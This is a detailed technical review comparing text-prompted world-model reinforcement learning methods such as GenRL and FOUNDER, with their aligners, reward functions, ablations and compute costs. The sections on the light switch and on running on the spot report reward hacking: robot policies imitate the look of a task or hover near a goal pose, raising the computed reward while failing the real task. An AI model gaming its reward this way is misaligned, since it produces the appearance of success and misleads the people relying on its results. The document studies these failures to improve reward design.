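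Zhou and colleagues also tried learning the shift from images to text with a separate set of captioned images. This generally worked better than using plain noise, but the result depended on how closely the captioned images resembled the target images, and few captioned images resemble a simulated Cheetah.

### GenRL's aligner

Noise makes the connector's own task harder. Once blurred, the embeddings of two similar clips can overlap, and the connector then has to compromise between their latent states. Mazzaglia and colleagues avoid this by giving the noise to a separate network, the aligner $f_\psi$. They add noise to a video embedding and train the aligner to recover the original:

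$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \big\|\,e^{(v)} - f_\psi\big(e^{(v)} + \text{noise}\big)\big\|_2^2$$

The paper writes the aligner's loss with the sentence embedding $e^{(l)}$ as the input, but the recordings have no captions, so training uses the video embedding with added noise instead. The aligner is a small U-Net, a network that compresses its input and then expands it. Its middle layer is half the size of the 768-number embedding. For a text prompt, InternVideo2 computes the sentence's embedding, the aligner moves it towards the video embeddings, and the connector turns the result into eight latent states.

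It may seem odd that a network can correct sentences without training on any. A simplified linear aligner shows how this is possible. Suppose that along some direction the clips' embeddings have average $\mu$ and variance $\lambda$, and that the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. Given a noisy coordinate $\tilde{x}$, the best linear estimate of the original is

$$\hat{x} = \mu + \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \sigma^2}\,(\tilde{x} - \mu).$$

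The fraction is close to 1 for coordinates where the clips differ a lot, so the aligner leaves those almost unchanged. If the clips do not differ at all in a coordinate, the fraction is 0 and the aligner returns $\mu$ for any input. The aligner therefore removes the gap if it lies in a direction where the clips do not differ, as Zhang's team found for CLIP. With little noise, it would turn the running sentence (0.8, 0, −0.6) into something very close to the running clip, (0.8, 0, 0.6).

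The real aligner is not linear, and a sentence may lie further from the clips than any noised embedding the aligner trained on, so this gives reason to expect the method to work but does not prove that it will. The same formula also predicts that the aligner will replace any content that does not vary in the recordings with the robot's average. This may help with "spider running fast", because the dataset contains no spiders and the connector needs only the running. It would hurt a prompt whose important detail never varies in the data.

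Because the connector is trained without noise, a video prompt can skip the aligner and reach the connector unchanged, and trying another noise level means retraining only the small aligner. Mazzaglia's team state that the noise-free connector predicts latent states from video embeddings more accurately than a noisy one and handles text about as well. Their ablation does not include a policy trained with a noisy connector, so it is unknown how much the aligner improves task scores over the earlier remedy.

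FOUNDER also relies on the aligner for text prompts, but Wang and colleagues report no scores without it.

### What happens without the aligner

Mazzaglia's team removed the aligner from GenRL and added it to two methods that normally do without it. One was WM-CLIP. The other was TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains on the stored recordings without a world model. Its reward is the similarity between the prompt and InternVideo2's embedding of the last eight frames. The averages cover the full set of tasks:

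| | GenRL without aligner | GenRL | WM-CLIP | WM-CLIP with aligner | TD3 | TD3 with aligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Stickman | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Walker | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Kitchen | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Quadruped | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Overall | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

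Without the aligner, GenRL's performance collapses in every domain, while WM-CLIP and TD3 barely change overall. Mazzaglia and colleagues attribute this to how each method uses the sentence embedding. GenRL feeds it to another network, the connector, whose output can be almost anything when the input is so unlike its training data. WM-CLIP and TD3 only compare the embedding with video embeddings.

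In the three-coordinate example, the running sentence gives the running clip a reward of 0.28 and the lying clip −0.36 without an aligner. A perfect aligner raises these to 1.00 and 0.36. Both rewards rise by 0.72, so the difference between them is still 0.64. Adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change which policy is best, as long as all episodes have the same length.

Cheetah is an exception, as TD3's score there rose from 0.31 to 0.77, which the paper does not explain. The real gap is only approximately constant, and an aligner that moves sentences towards the robot's clips can also change the content part of the embedding and therefore how behaviours are ranked. This might have helped on Cheetah's three tasks and hurt slightly on Walker's.

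The ablation is some evidence against translating prompts into latent states, because GenRL does better than WM-CLIP overall only with a correction, the aligner, that WM-CLIP does not need. There is good evidence that the aligner helps, since removing it lowers performance by far more than the standard errors, which are 0.02 or less in the locomotion domains.

### Choosing the words

The aligner corrects where a sentence lies in the space, but it cannot supply a meaning that InternVideo2 did not encode, so the wording of the prompt matters a great deal. The prompts that Mazzaglia's team tuned for InternVideo2 reflect its bias towards human actions. The prompt for making Walker or Stickman sit on its knees is "praying", and the one for boxing is "punch". Two Cheetah tasks use "running like a quadruped" and "standing like a human". Several prompts include "fast" or "clean" because a robot can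 walk in many styles. The kitchen prompt "the burner becomes red" describes the visible result instead of the action.

No prompt wording seems to control the direction of a flip. InternVideo2 has difficulty distinguishing forward from backward, so Mazzaglia et al. count flips in either direction as correct, even though the prompt for the Walker agent is "doing backflips". The connector can output states in either order, but only if the embedding encodes the direction.

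Wang and colleagues changed some of these prompts for FOUNDER. "Run fast clean" became "run fast clean like a human", and "spider running fast" became "running fast clean like a quadruped spider". They kept the original wording for the baselines, so part of FOUNDER's lead on those tasks could come from better prompts. The wording cannot explain its lead in the kitchen, where the four tasks that appear in both papers have identical prompts. With "activate the light", FOUNDER scored 0.97 and the rerun of GenRL scored 0.

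Neither paper reports scores for untuned prompts or how many versions the researchers tried, and GenRL's paper doesn't explain how they chose between versions. If they chose by comparing the true scores of trained policies, the wording of the prompts reflects some information from the reward function, and the results would overstate what a user without a reward function could expect. Choosing by looking at the decoded target would avoid this.

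### Looking at the target before training

GenRL allows that second way of choosing because the world model's decoder can turn the target into a short video. This takes a single pass through the networks, whereas training a policy for one prompt takes up to five hours. A plain similarity reward provides no target to decode, so a user generally has to train an agent to find out which behaviour the prompt rewards.

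In the kitchen environment, Mazzaglia and colleagues got sensible videos from the prompts "moving to the left" and "staying still". Even "swan pose" worked: the robot arm imitated the shape of a swan. If "sitting on the knees" produced a robot lying flat, a user could quickly try "praying" instead.

If a sentence decodes to the wrong video, InternVideo2 may have embedded the sentence poorly, the aligner may have moved the embedding too far, or the connector may have produced the wrong states. A video prompt for the same task can narrow this down because it bypasses the aligner. If its decoded target looks right, the problem lies in the sentence's embedding or in the aligner. In Minecraft, the decoded images are so blurred that this check is of limited use.

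A good-looking video can also mislead. The decoder has learned only from images of one robot in one setting, so it will tend to draw that robot cleanly even when the prompt makes no sense. The video also doesn't show whether the policy can carry out the behaviour. For example, the kitchen arm may be asked to open a cabinet that was probably never opened in the recordings, and it may reach for the door but leave it closed. Even when the behaviour is possible, the reward may favour a policy that only copies its appearance.

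The check would be even weaker for FOUNDER, because its single goal state decodes to one still image. That image can show a running pose but not the speed stored in the state's memory.

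## Turning the latent target into a reward

The actor and critic need a reward for every imagined step, so even a perfect target can't train a policy by itself. GenRL computes this reward by comparing the imagined states with the target states in order, while FOUNDER estimates how many time steps separate each imagined state from the goal state. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, classes GenRL's measure as a spatial distance, which quantifies how similar two states are. The survey describes temporal distance as a more grounded signal because that distance reflects progress towards the goal. FOUNDER's results support this for walking and running, but much less clearly for kitchen tasks.

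### GenRL's trajectory matching

Mazzaglia and colleagues treat the task as imitation: the policy should pass through the same states as the target. At each step of a rollout, the dynamics predictor gives a distribution over the agent's next state, and the connector gives one over the target's next state. The policy's parameters $\theta$ should make the discounted sum of the distances between them as small as possible:

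$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \text{distance}\big(p_\phi(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\|\,p_\psi(s_{t+1} \mid e_{\text{task}})\big)\Big]$$

Reinforcement learning maximises a discounted sum of rewards, so the negative distance can serve as the reward. GenRL uses cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity. Dropping the constant, which does not affect which policy is best, leaves

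$$r_t = \cos\big(g_\phi(s^{\text{dyn}}_{t+1}),\; g_\phi(s^{\text{task}}_{t+1})\big).$$

Here $s^{\text{dyn}}$ is the imagined state, $s^{\text{task}}$ is the target state and $g_\phi$ is the first linear layer of the world model's decoder.

Mazzaglia's team chose the cosine over KL divergence because they found empirically that it made policy learning notably faster and more stable. KL would be the natural distance between two distributions, and GenRL already uses it to train both the world model and the connector. Two properties of the cosine formula probably contribute to these gains.

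KL divergence has no upper limit, so a few unlikely values can dominate the reward. If a variable in the agent's next state is certain to take a value to which the target gives probability 0.5, it adds 0.7 to the divergence. If the target probability is 0.001, it adds 6.9. Cosine similarity, by contrast, always stays between −1 and 1.

The other option is to compare states after the decoder's linear layer. A categorical variable enters the decoder as a list of zeros with a single 1, so two different values have a cosine similarity of 0 even if they describe similar situations. The linear layer gives each value a learned vector. If the vectors for three values were (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), the first and second would have a similarity of 0.8, while the first and third would still have a similarity of 0. A state close to the target can then earn more than one far from it, so the policy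 can improve gradually. However, the layer learned to help produce images, so a difference that changes only a few pixels may hardly affect the reward.

### Aligning the two sequences

Comparing states in order assumes that both sequences start in the same situation. A target for running begins in mid-run, but a rollout may begin with Stickman lying on the ground, and getting up can take longer than the eight frames that InternVideo2 reads. Mazzaglia and colleagues handle this with a technique they call best matching trajectory, adapted from speech recognition:

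1. Slide the first $b$ target states along the rollout and find the starting step $t_a$ at which the reward is highest.
2. Compare every state before $t_a$ with the target's first state. Compare the state $k$ steps after $t_a$ with the target state $k$ steps after the first.

Take an invented rollout of 12 steps in which the robot gets up during steps 1 to 4 and then reproduces the eight target states exactly. While it gets up, its similarity to any running state is 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. Once it runs, each state has a similarity of 1 to its counterpart in the target and 0.5 to the other running states. With $b = 8$, there are five possible starting steps:

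| Starting step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity over eight steps | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

The best match starts at step 5, so $t_a = 5$ and the comparisons become:

| Rollout steps | Robot | Target states without alignment | Target states with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Getting up | 1–4 | 1, four times |
| 5–8 | Running | 5–8 | 1–4 |
| 9–12 | Running | None left of the eight | 5–8 |

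Without alignment, steps 5 to 8 would earn only 0.5 each because the robot started late, even though it runs perfectly. Alignment raises the reward for each of these steps to 1, and the total over the first eight steps from 3.5 to 5.5.

Setting $b = 1$ would align the sequences on the first pose alone, which a robot might pass through by accident while doing something else. There would be no alignment if $b$ were the length of the rollout. Mazzaglia's team found 8 a good compromise and used it in all their experiments.

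The technique does not help much with getting up. Before $t_a$, the reward only measures resemblance to the first running state. A robot on its back may have to roll over first, which could temporarily reduce that resemblance, so the critic has to learn that rolling over leads to more reward later. The reward also does not penalize a late start if the robot is already in the right pose. In the 12-step example, it could hold the first target pose for four steps, collect the full reward for each, and only then begin to run.

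### The arm at the light switch

Wang and colleagues found that when GenRL failed in the kitchen, the robot arm might wave near the light switch without turning it on. They call this reward hacking, since the agent copies the look of the task without doing it. All six of their GenRL runs failed on this task, although Mazzaglia's team had reported an average score of 0.46 over ten runs.

In *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021), Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues trained an agent called LEXA to reach the situation shown in a goal image. They point out that cosine similarity between latent states compares the whole scene. The agent controls its arm directly, so the arm is easy to match, whereas an object moves only if the arm acts on it in the right way. A policy can therefore gain much of the available similarity by putting the arm in the right place and ignoring the object.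 They expected cosine similarity to suit tasks that depend mostly on the robot's own body, such as copying a pose. On 24 goal poses for Walker and Quadruped, LEXA with cosine similarity beat the earlier methods and trained faster than LEXA with a learned temporal distance.

This is consistent with the light-switch result, but the cosine reward cannot be the whole cause, because the version of FOUNDER that used it turned on the light in every run. GenRL's drifting targets may also contribute, since a waving arm may match them better than an arm resting against a switch. Replacing the cosine with temporal distance while keeping GenRL's targets raised the score on this task from 0 to 0.92, so changing either the target or the reward was enough.

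### Temporal distance in FOUNDER

Wang and colleagues took their reward from LEXA, which can also measure the distance between two states as the number of time steps between them. An arm can cross the kitchen in a few steps, so its position has little effect on this distance. Moving an object takes more steps, so the object's position has a larger effect.

In FOUNDER, a network $D_\theta$ learns the distance from the stored recordings, before any policy training. Two losses train it:

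$$\Big(D_\theta(z_t, z_{t+c}) - \frac{c}{T}\Big)^2 \quad\text{for two states } c \text{ steps apart in one trajectory,}$$

$$\big(D_\theta(z^i, z^j) - 1\big)^2 \quad\text{for two states from different trajectories.}$$

$T$ is the length of the sequence from which the pairs come. With $T = 50$, the labels look like this:

| First state | Second state | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory A, step 10 | Trajectory A, step 15 | 5/50 = 0.1 |
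| Trajectory A, step 10 | Trajectory A, step 40 | 30/50 = 0.6 |
| Trajectory A, step 10 | Trajectory B, step 15 | 1 |

The reward is the negative predicted distance to the goal state $z_g$:

$$r_t = -D_\theta(z_t, z_g)$$

When a robot's predicted distance from the goal falls from 0.6 to 0.1, its reward rises from −0.6 to −0.1. The reward is negative for every step it spends away from the goal, so the best policy gets close quickly and stays close. Wang's team also normalise these rewards to make learning more efficient.

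The second loss is there because pairs from one trajectory are never very far apart. Mendonca and colleagues explain that a predictor trained only on such pairs gives poor estimates for distant states, including goals the agent could not reach within one episode. The maximum label makes the agent prefer states from the same trajectory as the goal.

LEXA keeps retraining its predictor on rollouts from its latest policy. As the policy improves, the predictions should approach the smallest number of steps needed to get from one situation to another. FOUNDER's predictor stays fixed, and training it with squared error pushes its predictions toward the average time that the recorded agents took. If half of them took 10 steps and the other half wandered for 40, the best prediction is 25. Wandering is common in this data, since about a million of Walker's 2.5 million images come from an exploration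 agent with no task.

### Similar states with the maximum label

Two states from different trajectories get the label 1, which is wrong when the states are almost the same. For example, half a million of the Walker images come from an agent that was learning to run. Two of its trajectories may pass through nearly identical states, but a pair of those states gets the same label as a running robot paired with one lying on the ground.

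The damage depends on how often this happens. For pairs that the predictor cannot tell apart, the squared error is smallest at their average label. Suppose that a fifth of all pairs of similar running states come from the same trajectory, with an average label of 0.3, and the rest come from different ones. The best prediction is then

$$0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 0.86.$$

The runner gets a reward of −0.86 and the robot on the ground gets −1. The order is still right, but most of the range has gone. Normalising the rewards can widen the range again, but also magnifies any prediction errors.

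In practice, the network partly estimates whether two states tend to occur in the same recording. This may help with running. A runner returns to the same pose with every stride, so the labels for that pose are one stride, two strides, three strides and so on, and their average is a poor guide to the exact number of steps. But states from a real run seldom share a recording with states in which a robot moves its legs in place, and the network can learn that difference.

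Standing is a less favourable case because a robot that stands still is in nearly the same state for a whole recording. Almost identical pairs therefore get labels anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on when and in which recording they occurred, and these labels contain very little information about which of two robots is standing better.

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control*, avoid the fixed maximum. Their method, DTRC, uses the recorded number of steps only when the goal follows within $n$ steps in the same trajectory. For every other pair, including pairs from different trajectories, the label is

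$$y = n + d(e_{t+n}, e_g),$$

where $e$ is the method's representation of a state and $d$ is its own current estimate of the distance. The label counts the $n$ steps that the recording does contain and adds an estimate of what remains. The formula for $d$ also gives two identical states a distance of 0 whichever recordings they come from, which FOUNDER's unrestricted network does not guarantee. It obeys the triangle inequality as well, so the distance to a goal can never exceed the distance by way of some third state, and pieces of different recordings can join into one route. Finally, the loss penalises estimates that are too long more heavily than estimates that are too short, which moves the prediction away from the average and towards the faster routes.

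On 20,000 unseen pairs from PushT, a block-pushing task, the predicted distances correlated at 0.845 with the recorded number of steps. The control results are mixed. DTRC ranked in the top two of six methods on five of six additional tasks, but its success rate on a point-maze task was only 11.3%, compared with 28.7% for plain imitation. Yuan and colleagues specify goals with images, so their experiments do not show whether the better labels would help when the goal state comes from a sentence.

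### Running on the spot

The clearest case of reward hacking occurred in the cosine version of FOUNDER, whose robots ended up running almost on the spot. Wang and colleagues tracked its computed and true returns while training policies for Walker running, Cheetah running and Stickman walking.

On all three tasks, the computed return rose while the true return started well and then fell. The final policies either stayed in place or moved forward extremely slowly, and scored 0.21, 0.21 and 0.26.

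A policy might earn more reward by hovering around the goal pose than by running. Suppose a stride lasts ten steps, and a runner has a similarity of 1 to the goal state at one of them and an average of 0.5 at the other nine. Running then earns an average of 0.55 per step. A robot that hovers around the goal pose, shifting its legs slightly, might earn 0.8 at every step, even if its lack of speed lowers its similarity. A training procedure that works as intended would then find the hovering behaviour, because it earns the higher reward.

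A robot can less easily exploit GenRL's cosine reward by holding one pose, because the target changes from step to step and the pose soon stops matching it.

With temporal distance as the reward, the computed and true returns on the same three tasks rose broadly together, and the final scores were 0.78, 0.81 and 0.91. The cosine version's early success would be of little use to someone without the true reward function. They would see only the computed return, which kept improving, so they could tell when to stop training only by watching the robot.

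### The reward or the combination?

Temporal distance fixed FOUNDER's failure on running but did not help GenRL. When Wang and colleagues replaced GenRL's cosine with the predicted step-by-step distance to the target sequence, its overall average went from 0.60 to 0.59. They conclude that FOUNDER's performance comes from its overall design, and that temporal distance works only in combination with the rest of that design.

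Splitting their 19 tasks into locomotion and kitchen gives a more complicated picture:

| | Locomotion (14 tasks) | Kitchen (5 tasks) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenRL | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| GenRL with temporal distance | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| FOUNDER with cosine similarity | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| FOUNDER | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

For locomotion, the results support the claim well. Temporal distance lowers GenRL's average by 0.11 and raises FOUNDER's by 0.41, so its effect depends on the rest of the method. In the kitchen, there is no sign that the combination matters, since either change to GenRL (the new reward or the new kind of target) brings most of the improvement and making both adds nothing. The statement that temporal distance does little for GenRL is true only of the overall average, which combines a gain in the kitchen with a loss in locomotion. The kitchen averages are noisy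 because each uses six runs per task that mostly score 0 or 1, but a rise from 0.46 to 0.72 is too large to ignore.

In LEXA, Mendonca and colleagues expected cosine similarity to produce poor policies when the task involves objects, but FOUNDER with a cosine reward averages 0.80 on the kitchen tasks. The stored recordings may explain this, because they include images from agents learning four of the five tasks. The cosine version scored at least 0.97 on those four and 0.05 on the fifth, the kettle.

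The locomotion result also allows a weaker conclusion than the one the researchers prefer. Either GenRL's single-frame states or its changing target could explain the drop, so the experiment doesn't show which part of FOUNDER makes the reward work. The most likely candidate is the history in FOUNDER's states. Combining FOUNDER's single goal with GenRL's single-frame states would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include that experiment.

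### Agreement with the true reward

Task scores reflect other problems in training as well as the quality of the reward, so Wang and colleagues also measured the rewards directly. They collected the test trajectories that all the methods produced during policy training on seven locomotion tasks, and averaged the true and computed rewards separately over each trajectory.

Besides the rank correlation between the two, they report regret, the gap in true return between the best trajectory and the one with the highest computed reward, so a lower value is better. For the other two measures, the researchers turned each reward into a classifier. They grouped the computed rewards into two clusters, set a threshold halfway between the cluster centres, and counted every trajectory above it as a success. Precision is the share of these supposed successes that were truly good. Recall is the share of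 truly good trajectories that passed the threshold. The last column below adds the average task score on the same seven tasks:

| | Correlation | Regret | Precision | Recall | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOUNDER | 0.54 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| WM-CLIP | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| GenRL | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| GenRL with temporal distance | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
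| FOUNDER with cosine similarity | −0.02 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

FOUNDER has the best correlation and by far the lowest regret, but its lead in correlation over WM-CLIP comes entirely from Stickman. On the three Stickman tasks, FOUNDER's correlation averages 0.73 and WM-CLIP's averages −0.04. WM-CLIP has the higher correlation on all four Cheetah and Walker tasks, averaging 0.74 to FOUNDER's 0.41. Seven tasks on three bodies are a narrow basis for calling either reward more reliable in general.

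FOUNDER does worst on Walker standing, where its reward ranked the trajectories slightly worse than chance (correlation −0.11) and only one good trajectory in fifty passed the threshold (recall 0.02). The cosine version reached a correlation of 0.78 on the same task. This gap would fit with the distance labels for near-identical standing states being mostly noise, and with cosine similarity suiting tasks that consist of holding a pose. But the noisy labels are at best part of the explanation, because Stickman standing should have the same problem, and there FOUNDER's correlation is 0.54 against 0.27 for the cosine version.

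The poor ranking did not visibly harm the policy, which scored 1.01 on Walker standing. A reward can rank a mixed set of trajectories badly and still produce a good policy, as long as the behaviour with the highest reward is good. FOUNDER's regret on this task was only 0.09.

Wang and colleagues argue, for a related reason, that precision matters more than recall. A policy seeks high reward, so it will learn to repeat a bad behaviour whose reward is too high. If the reward for some good behaviours is too low, the policy can still learn one of the others. For example, in their data on all five walking and running tasks, the cosine version of FOUNDER had a precision of 0, meaning that no trajectory above its threshold was good, and no policy trained with that reward scored above 0.26 on average.

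The argument is sound, but a precision of 1.00 supports FOUNDER less strongly than it seems to. Precision depends on the threshold, and a threshold high enough to admit only the best trajectory would give many mediocre rewards perfect precision. On Walker standing, FOUNDER's threshold came close to that. Policy training uses the reward's value at every step, not a threshold. This includes the differences between poor and middling behaviour that an untrained policy needs to improve, and a reward with low recall may be too flat in that range. Regret is better evidence for the researchers' point because it directly measures whether the top-ranked behaviour is good.

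Even regret is measured only on behaviours that some policy had already produced, and a longer search might find new ones that the reward overrates. A good reward also doesn't guarantee a good policy. On Stickman running, FOUNDER's reward was close to ideal by every measure, with a correlation of 0.82, a regret of 0.02, a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.95. The trained policy still scored only 0.48, against 0.38 for GenRL, whose reward had a precision of 0 on that task. The world model or the policy training probably limited FOUNDER's score.

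## Training the policy in imagination, with or without stored data

Once a prompt has a target and a reward, GenRL and FOUNDER freeze their pretrained networks and train only an actor and a critic. The policy doesn't act in the real environment until the final test, so any mistake in the world model remains throughout training. In DreamerV3, the world model keeps learning from new experience while the policy improves, so its wrong predictions can be corrected.

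### The training loop for one prompt

For "spider running fast", GenRL first computes the eight target states. It then repeats these steps 50,000 times:

1. **Starting states.** GenRL loads 32 recorded sequences of 32 frames. The encoder turns each frame into a latent state, and the sequence model runs through the recorded actions to build up its memory.
2. **Rollout.** From these states, the actor picks actions and the world model predicts what follows.
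3. **Reward.** GenRL compares the imagined states with the target. It has to finish the rollout first, because it searches the whole sequence for the best match.
4. **Critic and actor updates.** Both networks learn from the returns that these rewards produce, as in DreamerV3.

If every loaded frame starts a 16-step rollout, as in DreamerV3, one update uses about 16,000 imagined states and the whole run uses about 800 million. The Quadruped dataset, by comparison, has 2.5 million images.

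An invented three-step rollout shows how the two updates work. With a discount of 0.9 and $\lambda = 0.5$, each return is the step's reward plus 0.9 times the average of the critic's estimate for the next state and the return from that state. At the end of the rollout, the critic's estimate of 6.0 is used for both.

| Step | Reward | Critic's estimate | Return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
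| 1 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.60 | +0.60 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 6.36 | +1.16 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 6.30 | −0.20 |

The third action had the highest reward but becomes less likely, because the result was slightly below the critic's estimate for that position. The second action becomes much more likely, mainly because it led to a promising state.

The critic learns from targets that contain its own estimates, so its errors can reinforce themselves. Hafner and colleagues limit this by also pulling the critic towards a slow-moving average of its earlier versions. For the actor, they minimise

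$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \left[\frac{R_t^\lambda - v_t}{\max(1, S)}\,\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \eta\, \mathrm{H}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big]\right],$$

where the fraction counts as a constant. $\mathrm{H}$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its actions are, and $\eta = 0.0003$ sets how much that randomness is worth. $S$ is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns.

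Dividing by $S$ lets one value of $\eta$ work for very different rewards. GenRL's cosine reward can reach 1 at every step, so with DreamerV3's discount of 0.997 a return can approach 333. FOUNDER's rewards are normalised distances on a different scale. Without the division, the same entropy bonus might be negligible for one prompt and dominate for another. When $S$ is below 1, the formula leaves the returns unscaled to avoid magnifying noise.

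A common safeguard when training on fixed recordings is to reduce the reward wherever the world model's prediction is unreliable. Wang and colleagues report that neither GenRL's code nor their own method does this. Rewards from imagined states that could never occur therefore count as much as rewards from realistic ones, which can lead to a poor policy even when the reward is good.

### FOUNDER's goal input

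GenRL trains a separate policy $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ for every prompt. FOUNDER's actor $\pi(a_t \mid z_t, z_g)$ and critic $v(z_t, z_g)$ also receive the goal state $z_g$. Such a policy could in principle train on many goals at once and then handle a new one without further training. LEXA, from which FOUNDER takes its temporal distance, does this for goal images.

FOUNDER does not use its goal input in this way. Wang's team train for 50,000 updates on each task, or 100,000 in Minecraft. Except in Minecraft, where FOUNDER samples its goals, the goal input barely changes during these updates, so training gives the policy little basis for learning what it means. When the trained policy acts, it keeps each goal for eight steps to make its behaviour more consistent.

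### Data-free policy learning

In the loop above, the recordings supply only the starting states. The actor chooses its own actions, and the reward comes from the prompt. Mazzaglia and colleagues remove the need for recorded starting states too, so they can train a policy for a new prompt with the pretrained models alone. They call this data-free policy learning. Pretraining still requires the recordings, but whoever trains the policy no longer needs a copy, which helps when the data are private, licensed or no longer available.

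A latent state is a list of categorical variables, so a program can replace a recorded starting state by picking a random value for each variable, but most states made this way are meaningless. If a state had 32 variables with 32 possible values each, there would be about $10^{48}$ combinations, and very few would correspond to a pose that the robot can take.

GenRL therefore mixes random states with samples from the connector. It draws a random vector, uses the aligner to move it towards the embeddings of real clips, and turns the result into latent states with the connector. These samples have a more coherent structure than the random states because the connector learned from sequences that the robot produced.

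Both kinds of starting state are single frames without a history, so they contain no information about velocity. In ordinary training, the sequence model can infer velocity by processing recorded sequences. It can't do this with the connector's output, which contains states but no actions.

GenRL first runs the world model for five warm-up steps, using a mixture of random actions and actions from the current policy. Policy training then starts from the resulting states, in which the model's memory contains information about how the body is moving and the mixture of actions has put the robots in a variety of situations.

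FOUNDER might not need the warm-up, since its mapping function predicts the memory along with the rest of the state. Random embeddings could yield starting states that already include motion. FOUNDER reports no data-free experiment, so this is untested.

Mazzaglia's team compared GenRL with and without recordings over ten training runs per task. Data-free training performed slightly worse overall but still beat the other methods. The difference was minimal in most domains, and in the kitchen the data-free version did better. The team presents the results in charts without exact scores and doesn't explain the kitchen result. Perhaps the connector's samples more often start the arm close to an object it has to move. The result could also be due to chance, since GenRL's kitchen average with recordings had a standard error of 0.08.

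The pretrained networks can be downloaded from Hugging Face's *Models for GenRL*. In principle, anyone can use them to train a new behaviour for one of the robots covered, with only a sentence describing that behaviour.

### Compute costs

All times below are for a single graphics card. TD3, the standard algorithm that trains on recordings without a world model, serves as a comparison.

| | Card | Pretraining per domain | Training per prompt | Recordings needed for a new prompt |
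|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenRL | V100 | About 5 days | Under 5 hours | Yes |
| GenRL, data-free | V100 | About 5 days | Under 3 hours | No |
| FOUNDER | RTX 3090 | About 3 days | Under 5 hours | Yes |
| TD3 | V100 or RTX 3090 | None | About 7 hours | Yes |

Wang's team timed both methods' pretraining on the RTX 3090, so the choice of card does not explain FOUNDER's shorter pretraining.

Data-free training is faster because the computer no longer has to copy recordings from main memory to the graphics card at every update. The times per prompt cover all 50,000 updates, but GenRL's policies usually converge after 10,000, which often takes only half an hour in data-free mode.

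Mazzaglia and colleagues estimate that GenRL becomes cheaper than methods without a world model after about 60 training runs. The table gives the same figure. Pretraining takes 120 hours, and each run then saves about two hours compared with TD3:

$$N = \frac{120}{7 - 5} = 60$$

The same calculation gives 30 runs for data-free GenRL and 36 for FOUNDER. Researchers reach such numbers quickly because they repeat every task several times. At ten runs per prompt, the nine Walker prompts take 90 runs, but the four kitchen prompts take only 40, so GenRL would not break even on them.

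Training a single behaviour for a new robot takes an estimated 125 hours with GenRL and seven with TD3, but TD3's policies scored about half as well as GenRL's. With downloaded models, GenRL needs no pretraining and is faster than TD3 from the first run.

Even three hours is a long time to wait for a response to a one-sentence prompt. Wang's team also tested HILP, which pretrains a family of policies in about 30 hours and then selects one for each new reward with no further training. Using the similarity between prompt and video as its reward, HILP averaged 0.21 on eight Cheetah and kitchen tasks, compared with 0.84 for FOUNDER. Wang's team attribute the low score to this reward, because HILP does well when given the true one.

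### RLZero

Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLZero*, also select from a pretrained family of policies, but they replace the similarity reward with imitation. Their method takes about 25 seconds per prompt on an A40 graphics card, where they measured three to five hours for GenRL. It has three stages:

1. **Imagine.** GenRL's text-to-video component (InternVideo2, the aligner, the connector and the decoder) turns the prompt into a video of 32 frames.
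2. **Project.** For each imagined frame, RLZero searches the recordings for the most similar real image. It compares short stacks of frames, typically three, so that the match reflects movement as well as pose. The recordings also contain the robot's joint positions and velocities, and RLZero retrieves these readings for each matching image.
3. **Imitate.** RLZero selects the policy that should visit states like the retrieved ones.

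The third stage depends on how the policies were pretrained. A vector $z$ of 128 numbers identifies each policy in the family. Pretraining learns to predict how often each policy will visit each state in the future, with later visits counting for less. It expresses this prediction as a product of two learned vectors, $\psi_z(s,a)^\top \varphi(s')$, where $s$ and $a$ are the present state and action and $s'$ is a possible future state. Multiplying the predicted visits by the reward at each state and adding up gives the expected return. The reward therefore affects the return only through one average over the recorded states:

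$$z = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\big[\varphi(s)\, r(s)\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the recordings. Pretraining also teaches the policy with index $z$ to do well on the matching reward, so computing this average is enough to select a policy.

For imitation, RLZero uses the reward $r(s) = \rho_E(s)/\rho(s)$, where $\rho_E$ is the distribution of the retrieved states. A state that makes up 10% of the retrieved sequence but only 1% of the recordings gets a reward of 10. Substituting this reward cancels $\rho$:

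$$z = \sum_s \rho(s)\,\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho(s)}\,\varphi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_E}\big[\varphi(s)\big]$$

RLZero only has to average the features of the retrieved states. This average ignores their order, so only the recorded velocities can distinguish a movement from its reverse.

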